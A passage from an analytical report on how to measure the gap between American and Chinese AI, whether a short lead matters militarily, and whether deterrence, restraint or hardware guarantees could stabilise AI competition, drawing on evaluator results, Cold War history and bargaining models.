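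| David Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | American lead in general |
| Anthropic | 6 to 9 months | Chinese models at the frontier |
| OpenAI | About 6 months | American lead in general |

The figures for GLM-5.2 are counted back from its release in June 2026. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI has not converted its results for Kimi K3 into a gap in months. It estimated K3's overall cyber ability from only one cyber benchmark, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

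The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by half a year. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with models that were about two months old. CAISI, using tests that DeepSeek had not reported, found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is usually shortest on the day the follower releases a model, and grows until its next release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by September on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. K3 fell in the ranking because several American companies had released new models.

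It is therefore hard to say even whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in cyber shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. CAISI's May chart showed the American lead widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

### Turning months into ability

A six-month gap between states matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR, an American research group, measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months.

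Suppose the length of the tasks each side's models can do doubles every *d* months, and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader has then had *L*/*d* more doublings, so its models can do tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long.

| Lag | If length doubles every 7 months | If length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times as long | 2.0 times as long |
| 6 months | 1.8 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
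| 9 months | 2.4 times as long | 4.8 times as long |

A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, which casts doubt on some reports that China is catching up. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can do tasks half as long as the leader can. The same is true of a follower four months behind if the length doubles every four months. If progress in cyber tasks sped up by that much between 2025 and 2026, AISI's shorter lag would be compatible with a gap in ability that had not narrowed.

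The military advantage that a ratio of 2.8 gives the leader depends on the work its forces do, and is not necessarily 2.8 times the power. If the leader's model can do 12-hour tasks and the follower's can do tasks of just over four hours, both can summarise an intelligence file that would take an analyst an hour, so the leader gains little there. Neither can be relied on for a 100-hour operation. The lead matters most for tasks between these lengths. METR's measure also uses a success rate of one half, which may be good enough for a search that an analyst can repeat but is useless for identifying aircraft.

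The follower can sometimes make up for a weaker model by trying again. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and the best American model did so in seven of ten. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, twelve attempts would give it a 72 per cent chance of at least one success. But on a guarded network, unlike in the simulation, defenders might close the route after the first failure.

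### Counting compute

Published ratios of computing power differ even more than the published lags, although chips are easier to count than ability. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 (a ratio of 25 to 1) and 2 per cent in 2027 (50 to 1). Elbaum writes that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1.

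Both figures could be right, because the Huawei figure compares what two companies make in a year and the other compares what two countries already have. Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, and in America, Google and Amazon also design their own chips. China has other chip makers besides Huawei, and its companies have acquired American chips legally and by smuggling. They also rent computers abroad, and Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asia. Huawei's share is therefore a better guide to how well China could manage if it lost access to foreign chips than to what its laboratories can use today.

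Raw totals leave out what the chips are doing. A country could have enormous data centres whose owners use nearly all of them for advertising, shopping and chatbots. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that would say more about national power:

- National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing output from its models at a given quality. The unit could be tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.
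- Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and the moment when that capacity is online.

Suppose one state has 100 units of compute but needs six months to move any of it to military work, while its rival has 20 units and can move half within a week. In a crisis that lasts a month, the rival has 10 units to use and the first state has none. In a contest that lasts five years, the first state's larger total would probably matter more than the rival's speed.

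The phrase "at a given quality" also prevents the common mistake of counting a state's chips without considering which models it can run on them. If an operation needs a model as good as Mythos Preview, a state without one has no inference compute of that quality, however many chips it owns. It may still have plenty for translation or paperwork. Neither measure is in use yet, and the second would be hard to estimate for a foreign country because it depends on contracts, security approvals and emergency powers that outsiders may not be able to see.

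### Hidden models and interested parties

Outside evaluators mostly test models that companies have released, and a state's best model may not be among them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models in private and that Americans would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. American laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true gap between the two countries' best systems could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

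Even for released models, what a model can do depends on who is using it. When CAISI measured what American models could do, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards that blocks dangerous requests from the public. That is a sensible way to estimate what the American government might have. But a foreign ministry that bought ordinary access would get a model that refuses much of the work, and might be better off running a weaker Chinese model on its own computers.

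Nearly everyone who supplies these numbers has an interest in what they show. DeepSeek and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, want customers to believe their models match the best. Anthropic says the American lead could be about 18 months if Chinese laboratories stopped distilling American models, and it is campaigning for the government to stop them. Sacks has used Kimi K3's success to argue against heavy regulation in the United States. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", although Stanford had reported a lower figure, 2.7 per cent, in March. A small gap makes Chinese companies look good and suggests that American export controls have failed.

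CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead, and The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But CAISI committed to a set of tests before it saw the results, and it published its scores and an outline of its method, so its figures are easier to check than an executive's estimate in an interview. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

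Better figures might not settle the political argument. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she writes that nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She found that people who accepted that Chinese models were behind still worried about a secret advantage or China's strength in other fields.

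### Net assessment

The US Department of Defense faced a similar problem with the Soviet Union. It had long lists of Soviet tanks, missiles and ships, but these could not show which side would do better in a war. In 1973 it set up the Office of Net Assessment under Andrew Marshall, an economist from RAND, who ran it until 2015.

Marshall had described the method in a memorandum the year before. A net assessment was to compare weapons and forces along with doctrine, training, logistics, costs and the time each side took to develop equipment. He wanted a diagnosis to show senior officials where each side was strong or inefficient, and he deliberately left out recommendations on how many weapons to buy. His office studied particular contests, such as a war in central Europe or a struggle at sea, and followed trends over many years. It also tried to work out how Soviet planners judged the balance,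 since deterrence depended on their calculations.

One of Marshall's long disputes with the CIA was about how much the Soviet Union spent on defence. In the early 1970s the agency thought the figure was around 6 per cent of national output. Marshall suspected it was much higher, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate. The revision suggested that Moscow was paying far more for the same forces than Washington had thought, and would find a long competition harder to sustain.

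A net assessment of AI would begin with a particular contest, such as an attempt by Chinese military hackers to disrupt American supply networks during a crisis over Taiwan. The analysts would need to know which models each side had approved for the work, how many copies it could run, how fast American staff repair flaws once a model finds them, and how many intrusions fail before someone notices. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts would be important if the defenders usually missed the first dozen failures, but nearly irrelevant if they caught the first. The analysts would also want to know how Chinese commanders rated their chances.

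Much of this evidence is secret, and some of it does not exist until the two sides fight. Marshall's studies could take years, whereas a leading model can lose its place in two months. But the time a force takes to repair its networks or train its staff changes more slowly than model rankings, so a study of those times would stay useful for longer.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The best-known failure to measure a gap between rivals began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many of these missiles Moscow would soon have. The declassified estimates show how the numbers changed:

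| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity to have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with no marked increase in the next few months |

With the last of these estimates, NIE 11-8/1-61, most of the intelligence community stopped believing in a missile gap, though the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and kept to a higher figure. Later evidence from Russia suggests that even 10 was too many. The United States was ahead by then, with several dozen intercontinental missiles, about 80 missiles on submarines and hundreds of long-range bombers.

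The analysts had started from what Soviet factories could build because they could see little of what the Soviet Union had built. The U-2 spy plane photographed only part of the country before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Its pictures showed no large missile force, but the missiles might have been somewhere else. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

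Soviet leaders had chosen to build very few of their first intercontinental missile, which was huge, slow to prepare and easy to hit on its launch pad. While they waited for a better one, they built medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. The September estimate counted 250 to 300 launchers for the medium-range missiles, about as many as analysts had expected. The analysts had correctly judged Soviet industry's ability to produce missiles but misjudged which missiles the leaders wanted.

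Satellites corrected the error. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, and by September 1961 later missions had covered most of the areas where large missiles were likely to be. There is no equivalent yet for measuring AI capabilities. A satellite can find a data centre, but it cannot show which model is running there or whether an army has learned to use the results.

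Several people gained from the error. John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the missile gap in the 1960 election campaign. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed but would not reveal the secret evidence. The Air Force, whose estimates were usually the highest, wanted a large missile force, and its contractors wanted to build it. Khrushchev used the threat of nonexistent missiles to pressure the West over Berlin until October 1961, when a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the Americans were. These incentives don't prove that the analysts were dishonest, but they gave the people who benefited little reason to question the high estimates.

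There is a serious case for erring high. An overestimate wastes money, while an underestimate might lose a war, and a missile force takes years to build. Suppose being caught unprepared would do nine times as much harm as preparing for a threat that never came. A government should then prepare if it thinks the chance of the threat is more than one in ten. Low estimates have also been wrong. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that American forecasts in the 1960s repeatedly underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would deploy.

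This argument is incomplete because, under the security dilemma, the rival may build more in response. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large a nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviets had reacted to the American build-up. He still thought the decision to build up had been necessary given the information available in 1961.

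A government can be cautious without asking its analysts to exaggerate. The analysts can report a best estimate of 10 to 25 launchers and the chance that the true figure is higher, and ministers can then decide how much to spend on preparing for 100. If the analysts have already added a safety margin, ministers may unknowingly add another.

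## When a lead in AI matters and how long it lasts

A government could know the exact size of the gap between two states and still not know how much to worry about it. The case for having the most advanced models rests on the assumption that falling behind is harmful and hard to reverse. So far, though, rivals have matched each leading model within months. Whether the assumption is right therefore depends on what a leader can do in those months and whether the effects last.

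### How a lead leaks

Distillation, which trains one model on a stronger one's answers, is the cheapest way to follow a leading developer. An ordinary paid account with that developer gives enough access, so no hacking is needed. Elbaum points out that export controls on chips can't stop this, because only text crosses the border. He cites Anthropic's accusation that Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, sent its models millions of requests through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

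Elbaum shows how much distillation saves by comparing a $600 experiment at Stanford in 2023 with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford researchers started with the already trained Llama and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions. Their $600 therefore came on top of the $82,000. A distiller still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it.

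Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much distillation has helped them. Elbaum thinks it very probably explains a significant part of their progress, because they lack the compute to discover frontier abilities by trial and error. He infers this by elimination, however, and admits the effect would be hard to measure. ChinaTalk's figures imply that following American labs in every possible way saves Chinese labs about seven months, while Anthropic's imply that distillation alone saves nine months to a year.

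Chinese military researchers also use American models directly. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reviewed by Reuters, that show researchers training Chinese defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. These documents are evidence of research and don't show that the systems are in service. Still, a military that trains systems this way doesn't have to wait for its own country's labs to reach the frontier, because it can get what it needs for a particular task from a foreign model.

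Published models and departing researchers also help rivals catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it. Researchers who change employers or countries take knowledge that rivals can't get from a model's answers, such as which expensive experiments failed. But none of these routes gives rivals data centres, trained crews or approved networks, so a state can keep a lead in compute or adoption after losing its lead in models.

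### Early access for the Pentagon

Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have important new models before anyone can copy them. Its digital and AI office would station staff inside the frontier companies, and if they saw a leap in ability coming, the department would negotiate a period of exclusive use before public release. The National Security Council would provide legal cover for the delay, and the government would pay the company an "overmatch premium" to make up for lost revenue. A recent executive order already lets federal agencies see some models up to 30 days early, if the companies agree.

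How much such a window is worth depends on how long each side takes to adopt a model. If both start as soon as they have it, the leader's head start in the field is:

exclusive window + rival's copying time + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

The table gives hypothetical cases, in months.

| Exclusive window | Rival's copying time | Rival's adoption time | Own adoption time | Head start in the field |
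|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If both forces adopt AI equally slowly, the leader's head start comes later but lasts just as long. This weakens The Cipher Brief's argument that a lead of a few months is meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The leader loses its head start only if it adopts more slowly than its rival. If a force takes twelve months to adopt AI and its rival takes six, extending the force's lead from one month to four would gain it three months, but adopting as fast as its rival would gain it six.

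Elbaum accepts much of this. He calls the window a reprieve and wants the department to use it to tune models on fresh data from the theatre of operations, with automatic checks that each update hasn't broken something that worked before. He also answers the objection that a rival could send a model hundreds of thousands of queries within days of its public release. He argues that American companies release new models every four to six months, so the next is arriving by the time the rival has copied one.

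That would keep the United States about one generation ahead, without widening the gap. The scheme has two drawbacks that Elbaum doesn't discuss. American universities and hospitals would have to wait for the model too. Foreign governments would also learn that American forces routinely hold a model nobody else has seen, and would have to guess what it can do.

### Gradual, abrupt and spiky progress

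The value of being one generation ahead depends on how AI's abilities grow as developers put in more resources. Pruet and colleagues describe three cases, and a six-month lead has a different value in each.

If progress is gradual, adding resources brings modest improvements. The leader plans somewhat better and finds somewhat more software flaws. The follower can do the same six months later, so it loses only what it could have done in those six months.

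If progress is abrupt, ability jumps when resources pass some threshold. A six-month lead then matters little while both sides are below the threshold, but it could matter a great deal during the six months when only the leader is above it. Once the follower has crossed too, the lead matters only if the leader has used those months to do something irreversible.

Pruet and colleagues use planning as an example of an abrupt change. A system's planning horizon is the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably judge the consequences. Some moves look good at first but turn out badly much later. If a trap closes at the tenth step, planners that can see eight or nine steps ahead will walk into it, but one that can see ten will avoid it. A force that can see twelve steps ahead could set such traps for an opponent that sees eight. But real operations may be too noisy for plans that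 long, in which case seeing further would bring smaller and more gradual gains.

The third case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields and ordinary in the rest. Cyber operations are the current example. A state with sole access to the best model for finding software flaws for six months can repair its own networks or break into others', but it gains no ships or missiles. A rival can respond using its own strengths.

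The resources needed to reach a threshold also matter. If an important threshold requires far more investment than anyone has yet made, only the United States and perhaps China could reach it. If it requires very little, small groups might develop destabilising weapons. Pruet and colleagues also warn that a state could spend too much on the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than rivals that invested more wisely.

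### What would make a small lead decisive

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its will on all others and keep that position, so winning one war, or being the strongest state for six months, would not be enough. For a lead of a few months to become decisive, all of these things would have to happen:

- The lead grows, because AI speeds up the leader's AI research more than the follower's.
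- The follower cannot copy the results.
- The leader turns its better models into usable forces before the follower catches up.
- Those forces can prevent unacceptable retaliation, including nuclear retaliation.
- No other state or group of states can later undo the result.

If the length of task that each side's models can do doubles every four months, the models of a leader six months ahead can always do tasks 2.8 times as long as the follower's. If automated research then cuts the leader's doubling time to two months while the follower's stays at four, after a year the leader's models could do tasks about 23 times as long. The follower would need another 18 months to reach the level the leader had by then.

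But the follower's doubling time would stay at four months only if it couldn't learn from the leader's faster progress. A company that sells access to its best model also lets rivals distill it by training their own models on its outputs. To make its lead grow, the company might have to keep its best models to itself and give up the revenue.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, largely because preventing retaliation would be technically demanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that without such an advantage, losing a race to advanced AI would be much less frightening, since other states could resist the winner together and might catch up. If a decisive advantage is out of reach, the claim that falling behind is hard to reverse is much weaker. But a government that wrongly believes such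 an advantage is possible may still act on that belief.

### Preventive war

Pruet and colleagues imagine two states, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to preserve rough parity. The follower can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting. If those benefits could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse.

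War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some division of the stakes that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they may fail to agree on one even when they know each other's strength and motives. A rising state can promise to keep sharing once it is dominant, but nothing will then make it keep its word, and both sides know this in advance (Political Violence at a Glance, *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*). In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

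A simple version of his model has a leader and a follower disputing a prize worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of receiving 1 a period from now. The follower would win a war now with probability *p*, and from the next period, when the leader's AI has matured, with a lower probability *p′*. War costs the follower *c* once, and the winner keeps the prize for ever. A prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, so the follower compares:

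- attacking now, worth *p*/(1 − δ) − *c*
- waiting, worth at most 1 + δ[*p′*/(1 − δ) − *c*]

The 1 is this period's whole prize, the most that the leader could give up to keep the peace. From the next period on, the leader will offer only as much as the follower could get by fighting then, which is the amount in square brackets. Rearranging the terms, the follower attacks when:

δ(*p* − *p′*)/(1 − δ) > 1 − *p* + *c*(1 − δ)

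The left-hand side is the future value of the follower's lost power. The right-hand side is the most that the leader can add to the follower's share this period, plus the saving from delaying the cost of war. With δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.6.

| Fall in the follower's chance of winning | Left-hand side | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting could be worth | Result |
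|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 | War |
| 0.03 | 0.27 | 4.0 | 4.33 | Peace |

If the fall is 0.3, the leader would have to hand over 3.1 times the prize to prevent war, but only one prize is available in that period. If the fall is 0.03, about two-thirds of the prize is enough. Ten falls of 0.03, one in each period, add up to 0.3 without causing a war. In this model, gradual progress in AI is much less dangerous than an abrupt jump, even if both end in the same balance of power.

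The follower may also doubt that the jump will happen. In this example, war is worthwhile for the follower only if the expected fall is greater than about 0.067. If the fall will be either 0.3 or zero, the follower should attack only if it thinks the chance of the fall is above 22 per cent.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects to treating the damage from war as a one-time loss. If a state cares enough about the future, any one-time loss is trivial compared with an endless stream of prizes, so even a small jump in power can seem worth a war. In his model, war instead destroys a fraction *d* of the prize in every later period. The declining side makes the offers, so it keeps what both sides save by not fighting.

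With the same δ and *p*, a fall of 0.3 leads to war in Powell's version if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but not if it destroys a fifth. The threshold is about 18 per cent. A fall of 0.03 leads to war in neither case. His version therefore supports the contrast between sudden and gradual shifts, but the outcome depends more on how destructive the war would be.

For very patient states, Powell finds that war is certain to be rational if the fall in a state's probability of winning is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy half the prize, the fall would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so no breakthrough in AI could make war rational. But if an attack destroyed only 2 per cent of the prize, a fall of just over 0.02 would be enough. Sabotage might do that little damage, though unlike war in the model, it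 would rarely settle the contest for good.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but could not have bound itself to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. Uncertainty about who would really fight also contributed.

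AI could add to such uncertainty, because a rival can't easily tell what an unreleased model can do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and concludes that the risk of war is significant. Other published assessments of that risk vary widely. Patell and Guest put Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group led by Burdette at the low end.

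### The dispute over racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as a state making speed the main aim of its AI policy in order to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. By AGI they mean systems at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. They say supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it alone gives a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who has that advantage, and that others are racing or will race.

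On these assumptions, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with an example in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also raises the risk of catastrophe, including loss of control over AI, deliberate misuse and preventive war. They warn against taking the exact payoffs seriously, but an example can illustrate their objection. If racing brought a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe with a payoff of 0, a side that raced alone would have an expected payoff of 2.8, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The dilemma would become Jervis's stag hunt, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to do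 the same.

Each state would still race if it were certain the other would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified then, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that a state's own choices affect what its rival does. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI was under way, but Trump's talk of winning AI makes that claim harder to defend for the United States.

Supporters also argue that a lead makes AI development safer. Aschenbrenner, for example, proposed using part of a lead to get AI under control. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) offers a model for examining this claim, in which skill helps a team finish first and care slows it down. The winner's level of care, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding disaster.

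In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by Δ and takes care *s*. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. The follower can overtake by cutting its care to slightly below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower therefore does better by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can take care up to Δ/*e* without losing the race.

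With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of avoiding disaster is 20 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises it to 40 per cent. The model therefore supports the claim that a lead can improve safety, but it also suggests that better relations might improve it just as much. It implies that two teams that know they are almost level will take very little care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that better information about rivals can increase the danger, so measuring the gap more accurately could do harm as well as good.

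The model assumes that the leader will use its whole lead to proceed carefully. A real company may prefer to release its product early, and it faces domestic as well as foreign competitors. A longer lead may also frighten the follower. A state two years ahead has time for safety tests, but its rival may see those years as its last chance to attack. Widening the lead therefore reduces the danger in this model but can increase it in one where the follower may attack, unless the leader can make a promise that the follower believes.

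### Restraint and hardware guarantees

Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader could similarly share models or computing power. Powell's work suggests that this could be dangerous, because a concession that suddenly makes the other side much stronger can cause a war. Handing over a model that takes a rival past an important threshold might have that effect.

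Patell and Guest examine a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would commit itself not to threaten other states' survival even if its AI made that easy. Making a large sacrifice now would not prove good faith, because an aggressive state would do the same. It has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war until it is dominant. Public promises are also weak. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might have little to fear from other states' disapproval. Future leaders may also have different goals from the leaders who made the promise.

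Patell and Guest find more promise in escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its commitment. The assets would have to be worth more than world domination to deter a truly aggressive government, and such an arrangement has little precedent.

Developers could instead write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. But users can often get around such instructions, and a rival would have to verify that there was no secret model without them. A model that followed them might still help discover a technology that soldiers could use without the model, or help build a successor with no such limits. The American government might also refuse such restrictions, since it excluded Anthropic from military contracts in a dispute over two narrower ones.

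Patell and Guest reply that complete reassurance may be unnecessary. An adversary may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. In the example above, the follower puts the chance of a sudden fall at 30 per cent, and measures that lowered this estimate to 20 per cent would be enough to prevent war.

Hardware could make a promise depend less on the leader's goodwill. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding to AI chips a secure processor that could verify how the chips are used and block forbidden uses. States might use such devices to limit the size of training runs, or to check that nobody was developing frontier models outside a shared international project. Each bloc might even be able to switch off much of the other's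 AI compute, so that whichever fell behind could make the leader slow down or share.

Limits on training runs would not stop developers from finding better algorithms, and a state with more chips could use them to search for such algorithms. Limits on the models' abilities would be more direct, but they would need tests that nobody could cheat, and evaluators do not have such tests. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the hardware might take several years to develop.

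Tampering is another weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. But a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and the sample would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The scheme would therefore also need supervised factories, records of where the chips go and inspections.

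States would also disagree about what to guarantee. Aarne and Petrie expect that a leader would rather promise only that its AI won't threaten other states' sovereignty, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. A follower would have reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while it still had military and economic leverage. A follower that waited until the leader's AI had produced an unforeseen weapon might be too weak to bargain.

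In one version of the proposal, the devices enforce rules that no state can change alone. A state that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement by producing new ones without the secure processor, but that would take time and give others a chance to react. In Fearon's model, this would replace one large fall in power with several smaller ones. But a state that secretly found a flaw in the processors might remove the limits on all its chips at once and then refuse to approve new rules for everyone else. The other states would face the sudden shift in power they had joined the agreement to avoid, while still bound by its limits.

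## The analogy with nuclear deterrence

Hardware guarantees would bind rivals only if they agreed to install them. Deterrence needs no agreement, because each side holds back in response to what it expects the other to do. Nuclear deterrence is the usual model, and writers on AI often ask whether threats could restrain rival AI powers as they have restrained nuclear ones, and whether a state with a secure deterrent could stop worrying about who has more.

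### What nuclear deterrence requires

The nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union was unstable at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how the United States tried to lock in its early advantage in the 1940s and 1950s by building up its stockpile. That advantage shrank from the early 1960s until each side could answer an attack with a devastating one of its own, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

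Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, name seven features that make MAD work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that favours halting the development of the most advanced AI, has a checklist of seven conditions for deterrence in general. The two lists overlap, and five conditions matter most for a comparison with AI:

- The punishment survives attack. An enemy can't destroy every submarine and hidden missile, so retaliation is all but certain.
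- There is a recognisable line. A nuclear strike is not a matter of degree, and no state can carry one out without crossing the line.
- Others can observe a breach. Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight.
- The victim can tell who attacked. A missile's path usually shows where it came from.
- The threat is credible. The attacker believes that the other side is able and willing to carry it out.

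Credibility was the most troublesome part of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. Nuclear threats are easiest to believe when they protect a state's own survival. Few people doubted that the United States would retaliate for the destruction of its own cities, but Charles de Gaulle doubted that it would sacrifice New York to avenge Paris, which was one of his reasons for building a French nuclear force.

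### Does a larger arsenal help?

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz agreed with Jervis that a state with a secure second-strike capability has what it needs to deter an attack and learns little by comparing arsenals.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about 17 times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara later said that he and Kennedy were nevertheless deterred from even considering a nuclear attack, because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived to hit American cities.

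Matthew Kroenig makes the contrary case in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He describes a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which each side raises the danger of war until one backs down. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal can run a greater risk because it could destroy more of its enemy's weapons and would suffer less in a war.

Suppose a state values backing down at 0, getting its way at *V*, and nuclear war at −*C*. If standing firm leads to war with probability *r* and otherwise gets the state its way, the state should stand firm only if (1 − *r*)*V* > *rC*, or equivalently *r* < *V*/(*V* + *C*).

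| | Value of getting its way | Cost of war | Greatest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the larger arsenal | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| State with the smaller arsenal | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Smaller arsenal, but cares twice as much | 20 | 990 | 2% |

Kroenig is therefore right that superiority can help in principle, even when both sides would suffer terribly in a war. But if the weaker side would suffer twice as much damage, it can offset this by caring twice as much about the dispute. Superiority would regularly decide crises only if it made war bearable for the stronger side, and secure second-strike forces are meant to prevent that.

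Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons help a state get its way. Kroenig found that in crises between nuclear powers, the state with more warheads prevailed more often. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied attempts to coerce other states and found that nuclear weapons helped little. Crises between nuclear powers are few, and the state with more warheads often had other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States also had far stronger conventional forces nearby.

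Fujimoto and Benz describe how, even with arsenals sufficient for deterrence, both superpowers kept seeking an advantage through larger weapons, more warheads on each missile and better defences. This made deterrence less stable and led to arms control agreements. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, New START, expired in February 2026.

The case for sufficiency is still the stronger one for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't automatically apply to AI. A state can ignore how many warheads its rival has because its own second-strike force would survive whatever the rival builds. To ignore its rival's AI models, it would need a deterrent that an AI lead couldn't defeat. A nuclear arsenal might meet that condition, but a frontier model alone can't.

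### Frontier models on the same conditions

A missile in a submarine deters attackers without being fired, but a model in a data centre poses no threat until its owner connects it to something that can do harm, such as a cyber unit or a drone force. Two states with equally good models therefore do not have a balance like mutual assured destruction, because the models alone do not give either state an assured ability to punish the other.

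| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment that survives attack | Submarines and hidden missiles | None from the model itself, and its data centres are large fixed targets |
| Recognisable line | A nuclear explosion | Ability grows by degrees, and one model does civilian and military work |
| Observable breach | Satellites and radar see launches | Outsiders can see a data centre but not what its models can do |
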